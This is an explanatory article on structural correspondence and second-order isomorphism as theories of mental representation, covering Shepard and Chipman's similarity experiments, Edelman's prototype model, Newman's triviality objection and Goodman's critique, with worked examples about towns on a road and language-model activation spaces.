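# Structural correspondence and second-order isomorphism as theories of representation, from psychology to neural networks

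## What does it mean for one set of relations to mirror another?

Structural correspondence is a match between the relations among a group of representing things, such as the dots on a map, and the relations among the things they stand for, such as the towns. A family of theories in philosophy and cognitive science holds that such a match is part of what makes an inner state of a mind or a machine a representation. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls these theories structural correspondence accounts and asks whether they apply to language models, computer systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. In psychology, the idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed it under the name second-order isomorphism.

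Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers all explain behaviour by appeal to representations. In *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a 2026 journal issue on representation in brains and AI, Sprevak and Fallon report little agreement about what "representation" means and how scientists should use the term. This section therefore starts with a few definitions.

### What a theory of representation has to explain

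A paper map of an island is a sheet of paper with ink on it, yet it is about the island. One dot stands for the harbour and another for the lighthouse. The map can also be wrong. If it shows the lighthouse on the wrong side of the harbour, a walker who uses it to get from one to the other will set off in the wrong direction.

A theory of representation must explain why a state is about anything, what in particular it is about, and how it can be about that thing and still get it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any acceptable theory of how scientific models represent to allow for error. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, for example, is inaccurate but still represents the atom. The entry also requires a theory to account for the direction of representation. A photograph of cracks in an aeroplane's wing represents the wing, but the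 wing does not represent the photograph.

We can explain much of how a paper map represents an island by saying that someone drew it to show the island and other people know how to read it. A brain has no such reader inside it, so inner states need a different explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a mental representation as an inner surrogate, a part of the system that tracks something outside it. What the system does with that part explains its behaviour towards the outside thing. The encyclopedia traces the modern debate to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that "direction toward an object" is the mark of the mental.

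Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as a dot of ink, a pattern of firing in nerve cells, or a list of numbers in a computer. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as the harbour. The same content can have very different vehicles (a dot, the word "harbour", a photograph), and a vehicle need not share any visible property with its content.

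In some collections of vehicles, relations among the vehicles line up with relations among the things they represent. A set of items together with one or more relations that hold among them, such as *is north of* among the places on the island, is called a relational structure. Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, compares two thermometers. In a liquid thermometer, a warmer temperature produces a taller column, such as one of 74 cm instead of 73 cm. A digital thermometer replaces "73" with "74", and the second string of digits is different from the first but in no way greater. Both instruments represent the temperature, but in the liquid one a relation among the vehicles, *is taller than*, lines up with a relation among the temperatures, *is warmer than*.

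### The definition, with four towns

Nicholas Shea, a philosopher whose theory of representation gives this lining-up a central place, defines it exactly. Take a set of vehicles, v₁, v₂ and so on, and a relation V that holds between some of them. Take also a set of items in the world and a relation H that holds between some of those. There is a structural correspondence between V and H if and only if there is a function f that maps the vehicles onto the items and, for every pair of vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ:

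V(vᵢ, vⱼ) holds if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)) holds.

A function sends each vehicle to exactly one item, and "onto" means that every item in the set has at least one vehicle. Under the formula, the inner relation must hold between vehicles exactly when the outer relation holds between the corresponding items.

Suppose four towns lie along a straight road, at 0, 10, 30 and 60 km east of its western end. A device holds one inner value for each town, such as a voltage or the firing rate of a nerve cell. Here are two ways to set up the device.

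| Town | Position on the road (km) | Inner values, first device | Inner values, second device |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 60 | 8 | 9 |

Let V be *is smaller than* and H be *lies west of*, and let f send each value to the town in its row. The four vehicles form sixteen ordered pairs, counting each vehicle paired with itself. In the first device, V holds for six of them (2 is smaller than 3, 5 and 8; 3 is smaller than 5 and 8; 5 is smaller than 8). H holds for exactly the six matching pairs of towns, and neither relation holds for the other ten. So there is a structural correspondence between V and H. The second device passes the same test, because its values also rise from A to D.

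The first device preserves relative distance as well as order. The gaps between its neighbouring values are 1, 2 and 3, and the corresponding stretches of road are 10, 20 and 30 km, so the gaps are proportional to the distances. In the second device the gaps are 1, 1 and 5, so relative distance is lost. The values of B and C are as close together as those of A and B, although the road between B and C is twice as long.

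We can measure the shortfall because the definition extends to relations among more than two items, such as *the gap between this pair is shorter than the gap between that pair*. Four towns have six distances between them, which gives fifteen comparisons of one distance with another. The first device gets all fifteen right, and the second gets thirteen. One of its errors is the one about B and C. The other is that it has a gap of 2 between A and C and a gap of 5 between C and D, when C is exactly halfway between A and D. The second device's correspondence therefore holds to a degree, in that it matches the order of the towns perfectly and their comparative distances fairly well.

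Whether the second device is in error depends on which relations among its inner values represent something. If the gaps between the values represent distances, the device misplaces town C. If only their order represents anything, it makes no mistake. The values and the towns are the same in either case, so the correspondence does not determine which description is right. Shea's answer is that it depends on which correspondence the system exploits, meaning the one it uses to succeed at a task.

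### Isomorphism and homomorphism

In the example, each town has one value and each value has one town. A mapping that pairs the members of two sets one to one in this way, and also preserves structure, is an isomorphism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, one version of the semantic view of scientific theories requires a model and its target to be isomorphic. Newton da Costa and Steven French require only a partial isomorphism, and Brent Mundy and Chris Swoyer have discussed even weaker requirements.

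A homomorphism is one of these weaker mappings: it preserves the relation but may send several members of the first set to the same member of the second. Every isomorphism is also a homomorphism, so the weaker notion covers all the one-to-one cases as well as others.

In *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* (2026), Maley uses a thermometer to argue that isomorphism is too strong a requirement for representation. Suppose the thermometer covers 0 to 100 °C and its column moves only in one-centimetre steps between 0 and 100 cm. The column then has 101 possible heights. If temperature varies continuously, there are infinitely many temperatures, so the two sets cannot be paired one-to-one. The thermometer still works, but it has a resolution, a smallest difference that it can represent. A rise of a fraction of a degree may not move the column, but when the column does rise, the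 temperature has risen. A many-to-one mapping from temperatures to heights describes this. Maley also points out that two stopwatches of different resolution both measure time, which would be hard to explain if representation required isomorphism.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, had at first defined the relevant kinds of representation by partial isomorphism. A mapping of this kind need not cover every element of each set, but it is still one to one among the elements that it does cover. In reply to Maley he now concedes that homomorphism is preferable, and the consideration he gives is redundancy. A one-to-one mapping forbids two vehicles with the same content, and he can see no good reason to forbid it. (He does not accept Maley's further claim that structural representation and analog representation are the same thing.)

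Maley and Mallory reach the same conclusion using functions that run in opposite directions. Maley maps the things represented to the vehicles, so the representation is coarse when several temperatures map to one height. Mallory, like Shea, maps the vehicles to the things represented, so the representation has spare vehicles when several of them map to one item. The stepped thermometer could fit Shea's definition if the items were bands of temperature one degree wide. Maley considers grouping the temperatures this way but finds the many-to-one mapping simpler.

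Shea's formula allows two vehicles to correspond to the same thing only if they stand in the same relations to every vehicle, including each other. Suppose the first device has a fifth vehicle, also with the value 2, and f sends it to town A. The formula still holds, because neither of the two vehicles with the value 2 is smaller than the other, and town A does not lie west of itself. If the new value is 2.5 instead, the formula fails, because 2 is smaller than 2.5 but f sends both vehicles to A. In a real brain or network, two vehicles are rarely identical in every respect, which is one more reason to treat correspondence as a matter of degree.

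### Different kinds of relation, and incomplete matches

The definition allows V and H to be different kinds of relation. They are the same kind on a paper map, where distance on the page corresponds to distance on the ground. They differ in the thermometer, where height corresponds to temperature, and in the four-towns device, where size of voltage corresponds to position on a road. A greyscale photograph combines the two cases, since position on the print corresponds to position in the scene and shade of grey corresponds to brightness.

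The idea is attractive as a theory of inner representation because a representation can match the relations among things without sharing the properties it represents. For example, nerve cells can fire faster as a joint bends further, so that their firing rates have the same order as the joint's angles, even though a firing rate has no angle. The older view that a representation resembles its object, now often called first-order isomorphism, would seem to require something warm in the head to represent warmth.

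Matches can also be incomplete because some elements have no partner. A map leaves out most of the footpaths on the island, so those paths have no vehicle. It also has features with no counterpart on the ground, such as the thickness of the paper. Partial isomorphism deals with these gaps by restricting the mapping to some of the elements on each side. In the second device, by contrast, every element has a partner, but some of the relations among the elements are wrong.

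### Reasoning about the model to learn about the target

A structural correspondence is useful because it lets someone draw conclusions about one thing by studying another. Swoyer named this surrogative reasoning in 1991. For example, a shipbuilder tows a scale model through a tank, measures the drag, and uses the result to make a prediction about the full-sized ship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any theory of scientific representation must also account for the possibility of such reasoning.

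With the first device, we can find the distance from B to D by subtracting the inner values, 3 from 8, and converting the difference at 10 km per unit. This gives the correct distance, 50 km, without anyone having to travel the road. The same steps with the second device incorrectly give 60 km, although both devices give the right answer about which town lies further east. How far we can trust the reasoning therefore depends on which relations the correspondence preserves.

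Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen hold that a salt shaker on a dinner table can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that this stipulation doesn't let anyone learn about Madagascar from the salt shaker. If a pepper mill on the same table represents Mozambique and the salt shaker stands to its right, one might infer that Madagascar lies to the east of Mozambique. But that inference relies on a relation between the two objects, which the original stipulation did not mention.

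### Activation vectors and activation space

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. In the basic design, a unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number (a weight), adds the results and converts the sum into another number, its activation. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs are good enough, while the activations change with every input. Mallory asks philosophers to distinguish weights from activations, because what a network stores in its weights may differ from what its activations represent.

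An activation vector lists the activations of all the units in a layer in a fixed order. With two units, the vector has two numbers, and one can plot it as a point on graph paper. With three units, it is a point in three-dimensional space, like a position in a room. The activation space of a layer has one dimension for each unit, and every pattern of activity is one point in it. Layers of modern networks often have thousands of units. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but the formula for the distance between two points is the same as on paper, with more terms in the sum.

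Suppose a layer of two units responds to the names of the four towns A, B, C and D with the vectors (20, 0), (17, 4), (11, 12) and (2, 24). By Pythagoras's theorem, the distances between neighbouring points are 5, 10 and 15. The distances along the road between neighbouring towns are 10, 20 and 30 km. Because the four points lie in order on a straight line, the distance between any two of them matches the distance along the road, with a distance of 1 in activation space corresponding to 2 km. This holds even though one unit's activation falls from west to east and the other's rises.

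Language models contain vectors of this kind for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the arrangement in Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta released in 2024. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector of a single token. The layer adds the outputs of both to the vector that it received:

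new vector = old vector + output of the perceptron + sum of the outputs of the attention heads.

The vector keeps its length from layer to layer, and a researcher can record it after any of them.

Researchers disagree about which of these things are the vehicles. Sprevak and Fallon mention single neurons (units), patterns of activation, and regions of activation space as candidates. Mallory proposes that both directions in the space and the distances that attention heads compute between activations carry content. The choice of relation matters too. The vectors (1, 1) and (10, 10) point in the same direction but are about 12.7 apart, so a network could match some outside structure in the angles between its vectors but not in the distances.

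## What did Shepard and Chipman propose, and what did the experiments show?

When someone sees a cat, some state of her brain represents the cat's shape. One old explanation, first-order isomorphism, is that the state resembles the cat. Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, traces this view to Aristotle and finds a milder version in the theories of vision of his day. Those theories assumed that the brain stores a description of each object's geometry, and that this description matches the object property by property.

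Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people perceive organised wholes, had proposed a different match, between the form of an experience and the form of the brain process beneath it. They called this isomorphism. For example, when a row of lamps flashes in sequence, people see a single light moving along the row. Gestalt psychologists explained this by proposing that the lamps produce the same pattern of brain activity as a light that really moves. Wolfgang Köhler thought that electric fields in the brain had the same form as the experience. In 1951 Karl Lashley and colleagues tested his idea by placing gold foil or gold pins in the visual cortex of monkeys, where the metal should have disrupted any such fields. The monkeys could still tell visual patterns apart.

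In both proposals, the match is between a single object or experience and a single brain state. Roger Shepard suggested an alternative in a 1968 review of Ulric Neisser's textbook *Cognitive Psychology*, and he and Susan Chipman developed it in *Second-order isomorphism of internal representations* (1970). They proposed that the relations among several objects match the relations among their inner representations. The inner representation of a square need not be square, they wrote, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon.

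They also argued against inner copies. If the brain made a square copy of a square, something would still have to recognise the copy as a square. Copying therefore amounts to "putting off until later the whole process of pattern recognition".

In this structural correspondence, the matching relations are comparisons between pairs. When one pair of objects is more alike than another, the representations of the first pair are closer than those of the second. To test the proposal, a researcher needs a way to find out how close two inner representations are.

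### The shapes of fifteen states

Shepard and Chipman asked people how similar 15 US states are in shape. In one condition people were given only the names of the states and had to imagine the shapes. In the other they saw the outlines. The name "Florida" doesn't resemble the shape of Florida, so in the first condition people had to answer from memory.

Fifteen states make 105 pairs, and it is hard to see a pattern in 105 similarities. Shepard and Chipman used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that turns a table of similarities into a map. Each item becomes a point, and items that people judge to be alike end up close together. The method works roughly as follows:

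1. List the pairs in order, from the most alike to the least alike.
2. Place one point for each item in a space with a chosen number of dimensions, often two. The starting positions can be random.
3. Measure the distances between the points and check whether their order agrees with the list.
4. Move the points slightly to reduce the disagreement, and repeat until no small move helps.

This version needs only the order of the similarities. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* explains that Shepard developed the approach in 1962, that Joseph Kruskal refined it in 1964, and that it is called nonmetric because researchers don't have to convert the judgements into true distances first. Order alone can fix a map because the order of many distances leaves the points little freedom. A flat map of 15 points has 30 coordinates, but four of those numbers only set the map's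 centre, rotation and size. The remaining 26 have to reproduce the order of the 105 distances between the points.

The axes of the finished map have no labels, so the researcher has to interpret them. Shepard mapped Morse code signals by how often untrained listeners confused them. One dimension corresponded to the number of dots and dashes in a signal, and the other to the proportion of dots. Judgements about colour patches gave a rough circle of hues, much like the one Newton drew. The psychologist Robert Gregson warned that some map will always fit with enough dimensions, so a map is informative only if it has few dimensions and they make sense.

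In the study of the states, the map made from people's judgements of imagined shapes was very similar to the one made from their judgements of visible outlines. Different people also produced similar maps, and states with similar elongation and general shape lay near one another. Shepard and Chipman took the similarity between the two sets of judgements, together with their relation to the states' real outlines, as support for second-order isomorphism.

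Only the second result connects the judgements to the world, and it is the less exact of the two. The researchers inspected a map they had already made and found that it made geometrical sense. They had no independent measure of how similar two states really are, so they could not score people's answers or determine how accurate the match was.

### Which relations have to survive?

Similarity is only one of the relations that a set of representations might preserve. In *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1978), the psychologist Stephen Palmer argued that a claim about representation is incomplete until it specifies five things: what is represented, what represents it, which aspects of the first are represented, which aspects of the second represent them, and how the two correspond. Most of these are easy to specify for the study of US states. Fifteen inner states represent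 fifteen US states, one for each, and the relevant aspect is similarity of outline, rather than population or distance from the coast. But the study does not identify which relation among the inner states represents that similarity. The map shows that some relation among them leads people to judge as they do, without showing whether it is a similarity of firing patterns, an overlap between lists of features or something else.

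Palmer also distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic representation. In an intrinsic representation, the relation used to represent has the right logical properties built in. The inner values in the example of the four towns are intrinsic. If 2 is smaller than 3 and 3 is smaller than 5, then 2 must be smaller than 5. In the same way, if one town is west of a second and the second is west of a third, the first must be west of the third. A drawing with a dot for each town and an arrow from each town to every town east of it would be extrinsic. Arrows can be drawn in a circle, so the correct structure has to come from a rule about how to draw them.

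A map made by multidimensional scaling has built-in properties too. The distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A, and going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. If people's similarity judgements lack these properties, no map can match them exactly. Several critics of Edelman pressed this point.

Edelman ranked representations by how much of the similarity among objects they preserve. The weakest requirement is that different objects get different representations. A creature that met only this one could tell familiar objects apart but would have no basis for treating a new object like a similar old one. A stronger requirement is that each object keeps its nearest neighbour. The second device in the four-towns example meets the first requirement but not this one, because its values do not show that B is nearer to A than to C. The strongest requirement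 is that all the distances keep their order.

A mapping preserves the order of all distances in a space only if it enlarges, shrinks, rotates or reflects the whole space. Edelman therefore relied on the weaker fact that a smooth mapping from objects to representations, in which small changes in an object produce small changes in its representation and no change disappears, roughly preserves the order of distances among objects that are close together. For example, if the mapping stretches some directions up to three times as much as others, one short distance is sure to stay longer than another only if it was originally more than three times as long.

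### Shapes with a known arrangement

To test people's similarity judgements against the actual similarities among objects, a researcher has to know those similarities in advance. Shepard and Gregory Cermak took a step towards this in 1973 with closed curves generated from a formula, and people's judgements closely followed the distances that the formula defined. In *Faithful representation of similarities among three-dimensional shapes in human vision* (1996), Florin Cutzu and Edelman tested judgements against known similarities among more natural objects.

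Cutzu and Edelman used a computer to draw three-dimensional, animal-like shapes. A set of numbers controlled each shape, much as sliders might control the length of a leg or the thickness of a body. Each shape was therefore a point in a space of possible settings, and the experimenters chose points that formed a particular pattern, such as a cross. Participants saw only the shapes and were never told about the pattern.

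Some participants judged which shapes were more alike, some decided whether a shape matched one they had just seen, and others recalled shapes from long-term memory. Cutzu and Edelman combined response times and errors into a measure of how similar each pair seemed, then used nonmetric scaling to make a map of the shapes. In each experiment, the map reflected the pattern they had built into the shapes.

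They measured the agreement in two ways. The coefficient of congruence is 1 when two arrangements match perfectly. The Procrustes distance is the mismatch left after turning or flipping one arrangement to fit the other as well as possible, so it is 0 for a perfect match. They shuffled the points 100 times to find out how much agreement chance would produce. The table gives the results of one experiment and of a computer model that Edelman later described.

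| | Congruence | Expected by chance | Procrustes distance | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.66 | 3.14 ± 0.15 |
| Computer model | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 1.11 | 3.14 ± 0.17 |

Shuffled points reach a congruence of 0.86, which makes the observed 0.99 less remarkable. The Procrustes distance separates the real result from chance much more clearly.

Cutzu and Edelman could not recover the pattern from distances between the images themselves, so people were not just comparing the pictures point by point. In a control experiment, they moved all the parts of each animal to a common centre, producing star-like nonsense objects controlled by the same numbers as before. People's maps matched the pattern less well for these objects, so their ability to recover the similarities seems to depend on the objects being of a kind they know how to see. Sugihara and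 colleagues reported the same main finding in monkeys in 1998.

### Coding a shape by its similarity to other shapes

Edelman wanted to explain how a brain or a computer could achieve such a match without rebuilding each object's geometry internally. His model, which he called a Chorus of prototypes, codes a shape by its similarity to each of a small number of reference shapes.

Each reference shape has its own module, which in Edelman's simulations was a small neural network. The module is trained to give about the same response to views of that shape from various angles. The less another shape resembles the reference, the more weakly the module responds. The responses of several modules together give a new shape's position in a space of shapes, much as distances from several landmarks give a person's position on a map.

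Compared point by point, two views of the same cow can differ more than a cow and a horse seen from the same side. Training also deals with this problem, because a module that has learned to ignore the viewing angle measures mainly the difference in shape.

Suppose the system has only three modules, for a tuna, a cow and a car. The modules respond by degrees, so different combinations of responses can code many shapes that none of the modules has learned. Edelman contrasted this with the view of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that complex concepts are built from simple ones by something like the rules of logic. Edelman took that view to imply that such a system has just three visual concepts. In a test with ten modules, the system placed a giraffe, which it had not been trained on, near the other four-legged animals. Some placements were odd. For example, the closest matches to a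 manatee were the tuna, the cow and the car, in that order, which Edelman blamed on the coarse resolution of the system's input.

The "computer model" in the table is a version of this system, with reference shapes at the corners of the experimenters' pattern. The model predicts that some nerve cells respond equally to every view of a preferred object, and more weakly to other objects the more they differ from it. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues had reported three cells in monkeys that responded to an object from any angle. This is some evidence for the model, but three cells are too few to show that the brain codes shapes in general this way.

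### The objections of 1998

In a commentary published with Edelman's article, Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater raised what is probably the most serious objection to the whole idea of second-order isomorphism. They argued that objects in the world have no similarity independent of anyone's point of view. As the philosopher Nelson Goodman had pointed out, any two objects share endless properties and have endless differences. We can compare them by outline, by weight, or by their distance from Pluto. Their similarity becomes definite only when someone chooses which properties count.

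Cutzu and Edelman chose how to describe the shapes in their experiment when they designed them. Hahn and Chater concluded that the experiment compares two descriptions of the shapes, the experimenters' and the participants'. Their example was a pair of sequences, 101010101010 and 010101010101, which look alike although they differ in every position. People's judgment that the sequences are similar is wrong if we measure similarity position by position. It is right if we measure similarity by the pattern of alternation, but only because we took that measure from human perception.

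Edelman's article gives a partial answer. Many sets of measurements of shape similarity are related by mappings that preserve angles on a small scale, and a representation that is faithful to one set is faithful to all the others in its family. Edelman did not claim that any one way of measuring similarity is the true one. He suggested that which family a creature's perception fits depends on what natural selection has made important for its survival, and that two kinds of creature might end up with incompatible pictures of the world. This seems to be a reasonable reply, but it concedes a good deal, because the creature's needs, rather than the match itself, now determine which similarities a representation has to capture.

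Other commentators doubted that distances in a space could capture human similarity at all. Peter Földiák gave the example of a red cherry, a red bus and a green bus. The cherry is like the red bus in colour, and the red bus is like the green bus in almost everything else, but the cherry and the green bus have very little in common. In a space, if the first two pairs are close, the third cannot be far apart. Edelman had tried to allow for such cases by adding weights to the formula for similarity:

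similarity of A to B = sum over all modules of (weight of the module in this context × response to A × response to B × how well the module sets B apart from other objects).

Because the context changes the weights, the cherry and the bus can be alike for one purpose and unlike for another. Because the last term concerns only B, A can be more similar to B than B is to A, as Amos Tversky had found in people's judgements. The weights make the model more realistic but also harder to refute, since more kinds of data will fit it. They also move the model away from plain distance, which had made the match with the outer arrangement easy to define.

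A third group of objections concerned the parts of objects. Robert Goldstone imagined a set of objects with five parts each, where each part is one of 15 types and stands in one of eight relations to the others. A system that represented each whole object separately would need about 24 billion representations, while one that represented parts and relations would need only 23 elements. Edelman's model does not need a separate module for each object, so the figure of 24 billion overstates his difficulty. But he accepted that the model would need more work before it could support conclusions about how an object's parts fit together.

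David Andresen and Chad Marsolek pointed out that readers have to treat "rage" and "RAGE" as the same word, although their shapes are quite different. In an experiment by Jeffrey Bowers, seeing a word in capitals helped people identify it later in lowercase just as much as seeing it in lowercase did, and more than hearing it did. Some visual representations therefore seem to group shapes that look different, and Andresen and Marsolek argued that the brain needs a second system for these. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that visual representations in general preserve similarity of shape, but it is compatible with second-order isomorphism if the relation preserved is being the same word.

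### What agreement between judgements leaves open

The maps are built from people's responses, so they are indirect evidence about inner states. Martin Jüttner and colleagues used Cutzu and Edelman's method to test how well several models of image classification reproduced the similarities in people's responses. The models were based on quite different assumptions but did about equally well, especially for images in the centre of the visual field. Edelman also acknowledged that mechanisms other than his could produce his results. A match in similarities therefore does little to identify the inner states that do the representing. Neuroscientists later applied the same idea to brain recordings in representational similarity analysis, which at least measures the similarities among the activity patterns themselves.

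The judgements in Shepard and Chipman's two conditions may also agree partly because people used the same verbal descriptions in both. Zettersten, Suffill and Lupyan, in *Nameability affects subjective and objective measures of visual similarity*, found that the words people associate with shapes predict both how similar the shapes seem to them and how they perform on a more objective task. Florida, Idaho and Oklahoma, for example, each have a strip of land that Americans call a panhandle. Someone who remembers only that word could judge the three states to be somewhat alike, and would probably do so whether she saw their outlines or just their names.

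Even if we could be sure that the inner states have exactly the structure on the map, we would not yet know what they are about. Cyril Latimer objected that Edelman used isomorphism and representation interchangeably. He argued that an isomorphism relates two things, while representation also requires someone or something for which one stands for the other. Latimer would have replaced talk of representation with talk of isomorphism. Others have kept representation and looked for what must be added to isomorphism to get it, partly because matching structures may be far too easy to find.

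A match between similarities does not establish what a representation stands for. The hues can be arranged in a circle, with neighbours close together and opposites far apart, but so can the hours on a clock face and the months of the year. The experimenter knows that the points on her map stand for colours because she showed people coloured patches, and that information is not in the map. In Edelman's model, the link to the world is causal. A module comes to stand for cats because it has been trained on cats and responds when one is present.

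## Why is structural correspondence alone not enough for representation?

Structural matches are easy to find, because anyone free to choose the relation can always produce one. The mathematician Max Newman made this point against the philosopher Bertrand Russell in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Russell had argued in *The analysis of matter* (1927) that we know the unperceived world only through the perceptions it causes. For example, if someone hears two notes of different pitch, two different stimuli must have reached her ear. She can infer that the stimuli form a series that corresponds to the series of pitches, but not what the stimuli are like in themselves. Russell concluded that we know only the structure of the outside world.

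Newman objected that on Russell's theory, we would know only how many things the world contains. Russell held that we know only the world's structure, which means knowing that some unspecified relation arranges the world's parts in a certain structure W. But "any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure W", provided it has the right number of members.

We can prove this for a small case. Take a teaspoon, a bus ticket, a pigeon and the Moon, and assign them to the four towns on the road: the teaspoon to A, the bus ticket to B, the pigeon to C and the Moon to D. Call this assignment f, and use it to define a relation V among the objects:

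V(x, y) holds if and only if f(x) lies west of f(y).

V holds for exactly six ordered pairs of objects, those in which the first object's town lies west of the second's. The match cannot fail, because we defined V by the condition that a structural correspondence has to meet. The same steps work for any relation and any number of items, and *Is Structure Not Enough* calls this general result Newman's theorem.

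There are 24 ways to assign four objects to four towns along a road, and each defines a different relation among the objects that corresponds perfectly to *lies west of*. If correspondence were enough for representation, the objects would represent the road in 24 incompatible ways, and so would any four cells in a brain. *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019) describes a similar argument about computers, made by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1988. Putnam argued that any physical system runs any program of a certain simple kind, because someone can divide the system's history into stages and label them to match the program's steps.

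### Ruling out arbitrary relations

Newman anticipated the obvious objection that V is not a real relation because it is just a list of six pairs. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he argued that excluding such relations would not help. Suppose there are four events, named a, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that links a to each of the others but does not link the others to one another. The relation *has a name from a different alphabet* does this, and though trivial, it is more than a list. Russell's defender would therefore have to separate trivial relations from important ones, and Newman saw no way to do this when all we know about a relation is which things it links.

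Newman concluded that Russell needed to claim direct knowledge of at least one relation in the outside world, such as being close together in space and time. According to Isaac, Russell admitted the force of the criticism in a letter that year and proposed a relation of this kind. (Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a "not" is missing from the text of the letter, which would affect how we understand Russell's reaction.)

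The problem is less severe for a theory of representation than for Russell. He was asking what people can know about a world they meet only through their perceptions, whereas a scientist studying how an animal represents a road can examine both the animal and the road, and can say in advance which relations she is comparing. Shea (2013) points out in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* that requiring two specified structures to match is very demanding. If we had chosen *has less mass than* as the relation among the four objects, our assignment would have failed, because a bus ticket has less mass than a teaspoon.

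Philosophers have proposed general restrictions on which relations may count toward a structural correspondence. David Lewis argued in 1984 that some relations are "natural", meaning roughly that they mark real divisions in the world. *Structural Representation Again* (2013) applies this idea to representation and finds that it avoids Newman's objection, at least at first sight, because only a small share of relations are natural. O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, require the relations among the vehicles to be physical.

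Suppose the only physical relation we allow among the four objects is *has less mass than*. This leaves two of the 24 matches, which put the objects in order of mass (bus ticket, teaspoon, pigeon, Moon) from west to east or from east to west. Other physical relations, such as *is colder than*, might allow a few more. Requiring physical relations excludes those that exist only because someone wrote a list, but *has less mass than* is physical and still gives a perfect correspondence between the road and four objects that do not represent it.

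A restriction to natural relations may also exclude too much if it applies to the things represented. People represent which of two houses costs more, but *costs more than* is not obviously a natural relation.

Isaac thinks the objection rests on a confusion. A claim of isomorphism makes sense only if we have settled which structures we are comparing. For example, the fractions and the whole numbers have different orders, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions. One could invent a new order for the fractions that matches the order of the whole numbers, but this would not show that the usual orders match. Isaac also requires a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it.

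His example is the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They knew that the eye and its wiring carried the structure of a scene to the cortex, but not which features the cells responded to. Spots of light and dark failed to excite the cells. Then a slide moved too far in the projector, a line swept across the cat's visual field, and a cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel had to find the matching feature among those that affected the cell, rather than simply define one that matched its firing. This seems to me a good answer to the charge that claims of isomorphism in science are trivial, but it does not show that correspondence alone is enough for representation, because the answer also depends on the mechanism that connects the scene to the cell.

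### Goodman on the direction of representation

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) argues against the view that a picture represents something by resembling it. Resemblance is symmetric, so if a portrait resembles a duke, the duke resembles the portrait. It is also reflexive, since everything resembles itself. Representation is neither symmetric nor reflexive, because the duke does not represent his portrait and a portrait does not normally represent itself. *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives Goodman's conclusion that no degree of resemblance is enough to make one thing stand for another.

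Isomorphism has the same two properties. Every structure is isomorphic to itself, and if a one-to-one mapping from inner values to towns preserves structure, so does the reverse mapping. So if isomorphism were enough for representation, the road would represent the device.

Homomorphism is not always symmetric, but its direction does not determine which side represents the other. If a device has five vehicles for four towns, a function can map the vehicles onto the towns, but none can map the towns onto the vehicles. This asymmetry depends only on which set has more members. In Maley's stepped thermometer, many temperatures map to one column height, so if representation followed the direction of the mapping, the temperatures would represent the column.

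Goodman also observed that paintings resemble other paintings more than they resemble things in the world. The same is true of inner structures. Two identical devices with the values 2, 3, 5 and 8 match each other in every respect, including the size of each voltage, but match the road less completely. Yet if the devices represent anything, they represent the road, not each other.

These arguments show that correspondence is not sufficient for representation, but it could still be part of what makes something a representation. O'Brien and Opie hold that a theory of mental representation needs at least two parts, one explaining what gives vehicles their content and another explaining how a system interprets them. A theorist who accepts this division can say that the device interprets its inner values, while the road does not interpret anything.

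### One structure, many targets

Even when the relations and the direction are settled, a structure may not determine which vehicle stands for which thing. A different road has four towns, P, Q, R and S, at 0, 20, 40 and 60 km from its western end. A device has the inner values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and only the gaps between them matter. The natural assignment sends 1 to P, 2 to Q, 3 to R and 4 to S. The reflected assignment sends 1 to S, 2 to R, 3 to Q and 4 to P.

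| Pair of inner values | Gap | Distance under the natural assignment | Distance under the reflected assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | P to Q, 20 km | S to R, 20 km |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | P to R, 40 km | S to Q, 40 km |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | P to S, 60 km | S to P, 60 km |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | Q to R, 20 km | R to Q, 20 km |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | Q to S, 40 km | R to P, 40 km |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | R to S, 20 km | Q to P, 20 km |

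All six distances agree, so they do not determine whether the value 1 stands for the western or eastern end of the road. More symmetrical arrangements are more ambiguous. If the four towns stood at the corners of a square, 8 of the 24 assignments would preserve every distance.

One remedy is to require a less symmetrical structure. The towns A, B, C and D, at 0, 10, 30 and 60 km, have no such reflection. Only A and B are 10 km apart, and only A and D are 60 km apart, so A is the town in both pairs. B is then the town 10 km from A, D is the town 60 km from A, and C is the one left over. Large, irregular structures can be matched in so few ways that computer scientists have translated between the embedding spaces of different networks using structure alone, without being told which vectors correspond.

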